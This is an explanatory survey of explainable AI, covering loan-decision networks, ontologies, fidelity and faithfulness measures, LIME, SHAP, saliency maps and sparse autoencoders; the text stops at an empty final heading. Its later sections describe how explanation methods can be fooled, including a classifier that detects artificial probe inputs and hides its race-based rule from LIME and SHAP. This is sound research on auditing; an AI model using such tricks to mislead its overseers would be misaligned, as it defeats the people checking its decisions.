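# Post-hoc explanation, interpretable models and symbolic background knowledge

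## Networks, explanations and ontologies

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Much of it concerns neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples and usually become too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers mainly respond either by explaining a network after it has been trained or by building a different kind of model whose workings a person can read. Either approach can be combined with knowledge that people have written down as explicit facts and definitions, as in the older tradition of symbolic artificial intelligence.

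### A network that decides on loans

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, trained such a network on a public dataset of loan applications. The network takes each application as a row of features, which are recorded properties such as the applicant's gender, marital status, education and credit history. It then classifies the application as grant or refuse. Its output matched the recorded outcome for 85.98% of the test applications.

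Inside, a network consists of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $f$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to 0 for very negative sums and close to 1 for large positive ones. Units between the features and the output are called hidden neurons, and the loan network has one layer of them.

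A single unit is still readable. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, work through one with five yes/no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9, which outputs 1 whenever the sum is above zero. Suppose (the labels are not theirs) that the inputs stand for a credit history, a steady job, a degree, being married, and existing debt. An applicant with a credit history, a steady job and no debt scores 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the unit approves the loan. A degree would add 4 and being married adds 0, so neither can reverse the decision. The rule "if an applicant has a credit history, a steady job and no debt, approve" therefore always holds. Without the condition about debt, the sum can fall to −3, so the shorter rule is false. The full rule and two others (credit history, job and degree; credit history, degree and no debt) describe exactly when this unit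 approves a loan.

Hidden neurons spoil this because each one combines several features, so the effect of any one feature can depend on the values of the others. For example, self-employment might count against one applicant and in favour of another. A hidden neuron also doesn't usually stand for something recognisable, such as "financially stable". Craven and Shavlik explain that a meaningful property tends to be spread across the activations of many neurons, and that each neuron helps represent many properties. They were writing about networks with hundreds or thousands of weights. The networks that *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews can have millions, and the largest have trillions.

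Training sets these weights automatically. It compares the network's output on an example with the recorded answer, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The procedure does not favour weights that a person could interpret. The network also comes to rely on any regularity that lowers the error, including correlations that mean nothing to a loan officer. Stan and colleagues point out that such shortcuts can produce explanations that look plausible but do not reflect the true causal structure.

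The result is a black box, a model whose computation a person cannot follow. The cause here is complexity, but secrecy can have the same effect. If a bank refused to publish a simple scoring formula, the formula would also be a black box to its customers.

An applicant refused a loan may want to know why. Post-hoc explanation keeps the network and uses a separate procedure to account for its behaviour, for instance by fitting a small decision tree (a flowchart of tests that ends in a classification) to the network's outputs. The alternative is to replace the network with an inherently interpretable model, such as a decision tree learned directly from the data. The model is then its own explanation. Michel--Delétie and Sarker note in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* that the post-hoc route works with virtually any system, so a bank could keep its most accurate model, but that the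 explanation may misstate how the model works.

### What an ontology contains

An ontology is a formal description of the classes in a domain and the relations between them. Confalonieri and colleagues wrote one for the loan domain with 28 classes and 65 axioms, an axiom being a statement that the ontology takes as true. Some of the axioms they print are these:

| Axiom | Reading |
|---|---|
| Person ⊑ PhysicalObject | Every person is a physical object |
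| PhysicalObject ⊑ Entity | Every physical object is an entity |
| Loan ⊑ AbstractObject | Every loan is an abstract object |
| Female ⊑ Gender | Female is a kind of gender |
| LoanApplicant ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃hasApplied.Loan | Every loan applicant is a person who has applied for some loan |

Each class name stands for a set of things. The symbol ⊑ means subsumption, and C ⊑ D holds when every member of C is also a member of D. The symbol ⊓ means conjunction, the overlap of two sets. The expression ∃hasApplied.Loan describes the set of all things that have the relation "has applied" to at least one loan. So the right-hand side of the last axiom describes a set that the ontology doesn't need to name. A description like this, built from an ontology's classes and relations, is called a class expression, and much of the later research consists of searching for one that fits.

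Software can draw conclusions from these axioms. For example, it can infer from the last axiom and the first two that every loan applicant is an entity. The last axiom runs in one direction only, so it does not follow that everyone who has applied for a loan belongs to the class LoanApplicant. The axioms that Confalonieri and colleagues print also cannot express "female applicant", because they treat Female as a gender and not as a kind of person. Expressing it would take another relation, linking persons to their genders. These are modelling choices, and Confalonieri and colleagues note that other formalisations of the same domain may exist, at other levels of detail. This matters for anyone who treats an ontology as a neutral source of terms.

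The notation comes from description logic, a family of logical languages designed to keep automated reasoning tractable. The loan ontology uses EL, a small description logic that has "and" and "some" but neither "or" nor "not". Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) mention in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* that EL is widely used for biomedical ontologies, and that description logics also provide the semantics of OWL, the standard ontology language of the web.

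Ontologies separate general axioms, like those in the table, from facts about individuals, such as "Anna is a person", "item 17 is a loan" and "Anna has applied for item 17". The axioms form the TBox ("terminological box") and the facts form the ABox ("assertional box"). Confalonieri and colleagues use only a TBox, so their ontology contains no facts about actual applicants.

A knowledge graph is a network of named things joined by named relations, and most of its content is usually particular facts. DBpedia, for example, takes its facts from the information boxes of Wikipedia articles, and volunteers map them to an ontology that supplies the classes. Knowledge graphs and ontologies often occur together in this way, with the graph providing most of the facts and the ontology's axioms determining what follows from them. A plain list of concept names ("income", "credit history", "married")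 contains neither facts nor axioms. It can provide labels for an explanation, but a program cannot infer from it that one label is more general than another or that two labels exclude each other.

"Background knowledge" here means facts and relations that people have written down in symbolic form, independently of the network they want to explain. Large language models are the hardest case to classify. A model asked whether every loan applicant is a person will very likely answer yes, but the information behind that answer is spread across numerical weights, as in any neural network, so a reader cannot look up, check or correct a line that states it. A language model can also generate an ontology in symbolic form, but whether the contents are better than the model's other output depends on who has checked them.

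### Where background knowledge can enter

Suppose the bank has both the network and the ontology. There are three places to bring them together.

One use of an ontology is to help extract an explanation from a network. Trepan Reloaded, the method of Confalonieri and colleagues, fits a decision tree to the network's outputs and uses the ontology to favour tests on more general concepts. The ontology affects only the tree and leaves the network unchanged.

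An ontology can also supply the vocabulary for naming the network's internal parts. If a hidden neuron is highly active for some applicants and inactive for the rest, an algorithm can search the ontology for a class expression that covers the active cases and excludes the others. That expression becomes the neuron's label, and the network itself does not change. But the ontology determines in advance which labels are possible, so a neuron that responds to something outside the ontology will get the best available description or none.

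Knowledge can also be built into the network itself, through its structure or its training. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) uses an early system of this kind, KBANN, to revise rules written by experts. KBANN translates if-then rules into a network. Nearly every unit corresponds to a condition or a conclusion in the rules, strong links represent the dependencies between them, and extra weak links allow for corrections. Ordinary training then adjusts all the weights, and another algorithm extracts the revised rules. More recent methods often keep the structure unchanged and, during training, penalize outputs that violate a rule.

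This last option changes what there is to explain, and it introduces the risk that a unit keeps the name of a rule while training shifts its weights towards computing something else. Towell and Shavlik's labels are correct only if training leaves the meaning of each unit more or less intact. They state this as an assumption and report that the meanings in their own networks were usually quite stable, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

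Stan and colleagues sort 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 along similar lines: 79 extract symbols from a network after training, 71 inject symbolic knowledge before or during training, and 123 describe hybrids that combine neural and symbolic components from the start. Their categories do not quite match the three places above, because an explanation can be symbolic without drawing on background knowledge. For example, the rules for Craven and Shavlik's five-input unit are purely logical, but they come from the weights alone.

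### Expert systems and the first rule extraction

Early AI programs could explain their conclusions much more easily. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised physicians on treating infections, applied several hundred hand-written rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it explained its conclusions by printing the rules it had used. When MYCIN asked whether an infection was acquired in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply: the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), so if the infection was not acquired in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteria. The physician could also type HOW to ask about any of those established facts, and MYCIN would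 display the rules it had used to infer the fact or note that the physician had supplied it in an earlier answer.

Displaying the rule gave an explanation very close to the program, since the rule on the screen was the rule that ran. But Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, observed that such a printout describes what a program did and cannot justify it, because the rule does not contain the medical reasoning behind it. An expert system can perform well with no record of why its rules are sound. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and noted their questions. Some asked how the program calculated a figure. Others asked why a step made medical sense, such as temporarily reducing the dose before surgery, which can make patients more sensitive to the drug. Still others did not understand what a term meant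 in the program.

Swartout responded to the request for reasons by giving the system a separate model of the domain, with causal relations and class hierarchies, and recording how each part of the program derived from it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* similarly argues that rules like MYCIN's compress an underlying model of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can support them. The idea of improving explanations with background knowledge therefore predates the current interest in neural networks, and it arose for systems whose rules were already visible.

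Neural networks had no explicit rules to print, so researchers tried to extract rules from them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the many attempts in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. The obvious approach is to test candidate rules against the network one at a time, but there are usually too many. Each yes/no feature can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent, so $n$ features allow $3^n$ possible rules, or almost 3.5 billion for twenty features. Towell and Shavlik reduced the work by grouping links with similar weights and looking for rules of the form "if at least 3 of these 4 conditions hold". On two problems from molecular biology, their rules came close to the accuracy of the original networks. They also warned that extracted rules, unless they copy the network outright, will leave out some of what it does and add things it does not do, mostly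 because many weak links omitted from the rules can have a large combined effect. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem. His algorithm, Trepan, queries the network for its outputs and grows a decision tree that approximates them.

### Two questions

Using an ontology to explain a network raises two questions that are easily confused. One is whether the background knowledge makes an explanation more faithful, meaning closer to what the network uses to reach its output. The other is whether it makes the explanation more useful, meaning that people do measurably better at some task when they have the explanation.

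An explanation can be easy to use without matching the network closely, or the reverse. Suppose the loan network relies heavily on credit history, but the bank's ontology has no class for it. A tree restricted to the ontology's terms may be short, familiar and quick to use, yet leave out the feature that decided most cases. A rule set, by contrast, can match the network almost perfectly but be too long for a loan officer to apply. Stan and colleagues caution that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation comprehensible, and that size, wording and presentation all matter. They also found few studies in their corpus that had tested explanations on people.

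## Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

A bank that fits a decision tree to its loan network needs some way of telling whether the tree describes the network. The easiest thing to measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. For a network $B$, a tree $E$ and $n$ applications $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity}(E,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[E(x_i)=B(x_i)]$$

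where the term in the sum is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ. The formula ignores what actually happened to the loans, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to a network that is often wrong. The result also depends on which applications the bank uses for the comparison.

### A tree that splits on postcode

In an invented example, a network approves every applicant with a good credit history, refuses everyone else, and uses no other feature. Its 100 applicants live in two postcodes:

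| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit history (network approves) | 56 | 4 |
| Poor credit history (network refuses) | 4 | 36 |

A tree with the single test "approve if the postcode is north" agrees with the network on 56 + 36 = 92 of the 100 applicants. Its fidelity is therefore 92%, even though postcode is not the reason for the network's decisions.

The bank can expose the error by changing each applicant's postcode while holding credit history fixed. The network's decisions stay the same, because it doesn't use postcode. The tree reverses every decision, so the two now agree only on the 8 applicants they disagreed about before, and fidelity drops from 92% to 8%.

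With a perfect correlation, the tree would have 100% fidelity and no set of real applications could reveal the mistake. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with two features that are always equal, where the network uses one and the explanation uses the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani also built a realistic case from US bail records, with a classifier that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates. They searched for a set of rules that imitated the classifier but used the other two features, which law students had rated as the most relevant, instead of race and gender. The rules matched the classifier on 98.2% of test cases. Of the students who saw the classifier itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the rules, though each group had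 only about ten people.

The distinction matters legally for US lenders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that a creditor who refuses an application must give the principal reasons, and that these must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually scored. Letters giving the postcode as the reason would be inaccurate for all 40 refused applicants, including the 36 for whom the tree gives the right output.

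### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It produces the kind of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the model's computation. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome in a setting such as a courtroom, where a judge may mistake it for the real basis of a risk prediction.

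They treat fidelity as a test of faithfulness that assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The postcode tree shows how badly this assumption can fail on a limited set of inputs. They also doubt that an explanation can be strictly faithful, since an approximation loses information and will diverge from the model somewhere. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, possibly for particular tasks or regions of the input space.

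Usefulness is separate from faithfulness and plausibility because it depends on how well people perform a task. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because they trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so the implausible ones help them when the output is wrong. The highlights help even though they don't show how the system reached its output.

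A faithful explanation can also be implausible and useful. If the loan network relied on the length of the employer's name, a loan officer might dismiss an explanation that included this fact, but a developer could use it to fix the network. A sentence like "we considered the applicant's overall finances" would be plausible after any decision but wouldn't help anyone predict or check one.

### An exact tree

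An explanation can also be faithful but of doubtful use. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a method that converts a network into an exactly equivalent decision tree. It works for networks whose hidden neurons pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each of these neurons is therefore either on or off, and for any given combination, the network up to its final function is a single weighted sum of the features. The tree tests the neurons one after another, and each leaf contains the weighted sum for the resulting combination.

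Twelve hidden neurons allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and 96 allow about 8 × 10²⁸. RENTT keeps the tree manageable by building only the branches that examples in the dataset actually reach. On five classification tasks, the tree's accuracy equalled the network's:

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Accuracy of network and tree | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 8 + 4 | 92% | 68 |
| Iris | 8 + 4 | 77% | 114 |
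| Diabetes | 8 + 4 | 75% | 169 |
| Car Evaluation | 8 + 4 | 94% | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type | 64 + 32 | 88% | 7,638,684 |

Four more networks of the smaller size, which predicted numbers instead of classes, produced trees of 39 to 201 nodes. The forest network, with 54 input features and seven output classes, has 5,831 weights and biases, and its tree has about 1,300 nodes for each of them. Even the small trees are harder to read than their size suggests, because each test combines many features in a weighted sum. Monke and colleagues themselves call the trees too complex to understand. The trees also match their networks exactly only on the data used to decide which branches to build. A new input can activate a combination of neurons that has no branch, and the missing part then has to come from the original network.

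They therefore summarise each tree as scores for the features. A feature's effect is its weight in the leaf's sum, and its contribution is that weight multiplied by the feature's value. For a network trained on the formula $y = 4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, RENTT recovered the expected effect of 4 for $x_1$. Two established methods, Shapley Effects and SAGE, ranked the three features in the same order but gave $x_1$ scores of about 0.05. Monke and colleagues count this against the established methods, but the gap is weak evidence of an error because those methods measure sensitivity and predictive power, not the weights in the formula.

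Scale is still a problem. Extrapolating from their experiments, Monke and colleagues estimate that 10,000 hidden neurons would require 31 to 630 GB of memory. They have not tested the scores on users, so it is unclear whether the scores are useful.

### Testing faithfulness

Nobody can check an explanation directly against a network's reasoning, because a person who could follow that reasoning would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models. Human judgement is a poor substitute for them. In the HateExplain benchmark, for instance, annotators highlight the words that justify their own decision about a text, and researchers can score an explanation by its overlap with those words. The survey *Reliable and Responsible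 Foundation Models* (2026) classes this score as a measure of plausibility. If a network relied on the wrong words, a faithful explanation would score low.

**Removing features.** One common test deletes the features that an explanation names and observes the output. Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for its chosen output, such as the probability of approval, and let $R$ be the named features. Then

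$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the network's output depends on the features in $R$, and a low sufficiency score, because those features alone nearly reproduce the output.

These criteria can rank explanations differently. Suppose another invented network gives 0.3 for a clean credit history and 0.6 for having a steady job, savings or both. An applicant who has all three gets 0.9. If the explanation names only the job, comprehensiveness is 0, because the applicant's savings keep the score at 0.9 when the job is removed, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it names only the credit history, comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.6. Credit history is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and the job is better by sufficiency.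 Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two criteria and a third, and argue that the right choice depends on what the explanation claims. For example, saying that the decision depended on the applicant's job is a different claim from saying that the job was enough.

Removing a feature also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a loan application without an income, so the output may change merely because a field is blank. Filling the gap with a typical value can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for refusal notices that substitutes values from an approved reference applicant. This avoids blanks, but the stated reasons can depend on which reference is chosen.

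**Intervening on activations.** A researcher can also test an explanation by changing a number inside the network. If the explanation is that a neuron represents stable employment and favours approval, the researcher can set the neuron's activation to zero and see whether the score falls. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats an explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if the explained state were different, and requires a test that could refute them. By that standard, a method fails if its explanations stay the same after someone randomises the network's weights. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes testing an explanation both by removing the step it cites and by supplying that step alone.

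A negative result is hard to interpret because, as Craven and Shavlik pointed out, networks tend to spread a property across many neurons. Changing one neuron may do little even when the network relies on the property. Setting it to zero can also create a combination of activations that no real input produces. A positive result confirms that the neuron influences the output but is little evidence that the label is correct, which is the more important problem for labels taken from an ontology. A neuron that tracks the applicant's age could cause the same drop as one that tracks stable employment.

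**Planting a known cue.** Researchers can also design a test so that they know in advance what a correct explanation should contain. They might add a small mark to the scanned form of every refused applicant, train a network on the scans, and check whether the explanation mentions the mark. The formula that Monke and colleagues used provides a similar test because it shows the correct weights. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true conditions as the number of features grew.

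The weakness is that the network may not have learned the cue. Monke and colleagues warn that if a network fits its data imperfectly, or has very many inputs, a correct explanation may differ from the expected one. So the tester first has to confirm that the network uses the cue, for example by adding and removing it. Even then, success with an obvious cue is limited evidence that the explanation method would find a subtler pattern in a real network.

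### Testing usefulness

The most direct test of whether people understand a network is to have them predict its output. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see the input and the explanation but cannot run the model. Someone who followed the postcode tree would predict 92 of the 100 original decisions correctly but only 8 after the postcodes changed, so it makes sense to include altered inputs. The explanations also need careful wording, because one such as "refused because of high debt" reveals the output. *The Alien Space of Science* gives the explanation to a second model instead of a person. This can show whether the explanation contains enough information to reproduce a decision, but not whether it would help a person.

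Catching errors is a different skill, which researchers test by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and asking which to accept. They have to count correct outputs rejected as well as incorrect outputs accepted, since an explanation that made people reject everything would catch every error.

For many applications, the most important test of an explanation is whether it helps people make better decisions. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study should compare people who see the network's output and an explanation with people who see only the output. It should also report how well the network performs alone, because people can improve with an explanation and still perform worse than the network. Stefanowski distinguishes experiments in which experts carry out real tasks from simplified experiments with lay participants, which can recruit far more people.

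Asking people which explanation they prefer is the least informative way to evaluate explanations. Stefanowski describes a survey with 148 responses in which people picked the best visual explanations of a network that recognised animals. Some of the choices correlated with the features respondents expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. The network may well have used the stripes too, but the survey could not show that, and it did not measure whether the preferred explanations helped anyone with a task.

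### When the vocabulary lacks a word

Background knowledge also tends to make an explanation resemble an expert's reasoning, whether or not the network works that way, because the people who write an ontology include the classes that matter to them. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats Lipton's warning that optimising post-hoc explanations for plausibility can hide a flawed decision process. An ontology can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

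If the bank's ontology has a class for postcodes but not for credit history, the restricted tree may well split on postcode and still have 92% fidelity. Changing the postcodes would show that the tree is wrong, but searching the ontology could not find the right reason.

The bail experiment suggests that fidelity might give little warning of missing features. Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation matched the classifier on 98.9% of test cases when it could include race and gender, and on 98.2% when it could not. They excluded the two features on purpose, but an ontology that happened to lack them would restrict the search in the same way.

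Someone who notices that an ontology omits race or credit history can add it. Adding the missing concept is harder when the network uses a pattern that has no human name. A neuron in a loan network might respond to a combination of the time of day, the rounding of the stated income and the length of the address. If applicants who fit this pattern are often self-employed, a search of the ontology may label the neuron "self-employed applicant", and a loan officer would have little reason to question the label.

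Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for both to share. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a language model's responses and another makes them more varied. Both properties already have ordinary names, so the demonstrations offer little evidence that people could learn a concept only the machine has. A new word for the loan network's pattern would also be less plausible than "self-employed applicant", at least until the loan officer had learned its meaning from enough examples.

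A search can at least report how many of a neuron's active cases its best label doesn't cover. Researchers can also vary features that the ontology doesn't mention. If the network's output changes, the explanation has left something out.

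## Explaining a trained network after the fact

Most post-hoc explanations in everyday use describe a network in terms of its inputs (the columns of a loan application, the words of a text, the pixels of a photograph) or its internal activations, without using an ontology. Many are feature attributions, which score each input feature's importance to one output. An explanation that draws on background knowledge has to improve on these methods to justify the effort of writing an ontology.

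### Local surrogates

A surrogate tree imitates a network on all of its inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates it only in the neighbourhood of one input, where a much simpler model may be good enough. For a text classifier, LIME works as follows:

1. List the words in the text and mark each one as present.
2. Create several thousand variants of the text by deleting words at random.
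3. Run the network on each variant and record its score.
4. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores, using at most $K$ words.

In symbols, LIME chooses the explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the network, $z$ is a variant of the input $x$, $z'$ is the list of words that remain in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and here it simply rules out any explanation with more than $K$ words. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

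LIME only needs to run the network, so it also works on a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. It returns statements such as "near this text, the word 'Posting' raises the score for atheism". Ribeiro and colleagues got almost exactly this result from a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the explanation consisted largely of words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which revealed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

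### Shapley values

Deleting one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. The invented network in the previous section added 0.6 to an applicant's score for having a job, savings or both, so deleting the job from an applicant with savings changed nothing. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known:

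$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known. With two features, both fractions equal ½. Starting from an applicant who has neither a job nor savings, the job adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the savings:

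$$\phi_{\text{job}}=\tfrac12(0.6-0)+\tfrac12(0.6-0.6)=0.3$$

Savings also get a Shapley value of 0.3, and the two values add up to the 0.6 that the job and savings contribute together. The network adds another 0.3 for a clean credit history, so that feature's Shapley value is also 0.3. All three features get the same Shapley value, even though losing the clean credit history would lower this applicant's score by 0.3 and losing the job would not change it.

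In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores plus a starting value sum to the output being explained. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if a network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score doesn't fall.

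SHAP is defined over subsets of the features, and twenty features have over a million subsets, so it usually relies on approximations. One version samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much like LIME but with different weights. It fills in the missing features from other records, which usually means treating the features as independent. SHAP needs a set of background records for comparison and the ability to run the network. It divides the credit for a prediction among the features, as in "of the gap between this applicant's score and the average, 0.3 is due to the job".

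### Gradient maps

Training uses gradients to measure how the error depends on each weight, and gradients can also measure how the output depends on each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used them to produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter for a class. For a class score $S$ and an input image $x$, the map is $\partial S/\partial x$. Pixels are bright where a slight change would alter the score comparatively strongly. Computing the map requires access to the network's weights, or at least to its gradients.

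Gradients fail when a feature has already had its full effect. Suppose the output is $\min(x,1)$ and $x$ is 2. The gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the feature. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline $r$, often a black image, to the actual input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1 S_i'\bigl(r+t\,(x-r)\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $S_i'$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1. Other variants include SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, which gives much cleaner maps.

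### Sparse autoencoders

Input features may be the wrong place to look if a network does its work with internal properties that spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form, in which $h$ is the list of activations in one layer:

$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=g(W_d z+b_d)$$

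Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to bring $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping only a few entries of $z$ active at a time. Since $z$ is much longer than $h$, each entry can stand for a single property. Researchers call these entries features too, although they are patterns inside the network rather than columns of its input.

The method needs full access to the network's activations and a large sample of them, but no labels. For each input, it produces only a numbered list of active features. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly or by changing it and observing the effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that such features were easier to interpret than those found by comparable methods. It also mentioned an "ambitious dream"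 of a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

### Testing explanations on random networks

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation produced practically the same map however many layers were randomized.

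They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which removed any real relation between image and label that a map could show. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for much longer. The method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so the image shows through even when the gradients are noise. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. A person who sees the outline may well conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

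Some methods pass these tests, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the failures depend on the choice of images. It used images containing more than one object, with networks trained to classify one object and ignore the rest. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So a method that fails on ordinary photographs may still be sensitive to the network in other settings. But passing requires only that a method's map differ from the map of a random network.

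Sparse autoencoders have now had a similar check. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions of the features or their activation patterns were constrained to random values:

| Measure | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (predicting properties from a few features) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
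| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built synthetic data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations quite well using the wrong features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the 7–9% figure may not apply to one. The comparison in the table is harder to dismiss, because researchers use those same measures as evidence that their features are meaningful. Either result suggests that a complete list of features is a long way off.

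### A classifier built to deceive

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs, many of which look nothing like real records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a model's dishonest owner could exploit this. They combined classifiers that decided purely by race or gender with a detector that could tell real records from artificial ones. The combined classifier applied the biased rule to real records and a harmless rule, based on some other feature, to artificial ones.

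The table gives the share of test cases in which the harmless feature displaced race or gender as the most important one:

| Dataset | Actual basis of the decision | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants' risk of reoffending) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the harmless rule used two features, the attack succeeded in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases, because SHAP has to distribute the whole output among the features and some of the credit went to race. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also made the same decision as the biased rule on only 75–91% of real test records, while those built to fool LIME always did.

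LIME accurately described how the classifier treated artificial records, but those were the wrong records to test. Although an honest bank has no such detector, training does little to control how a network handles inputs unlike its training data, so an explanation of the bank's network could also depend on behaviour that no applicant will ever encounter. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the unreliability of post-hoc explanations as a reason to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A regulator could also check for this particular bias by counting decisions by race, which would expose a classifier that decided by race alone.

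### Methods that disagree

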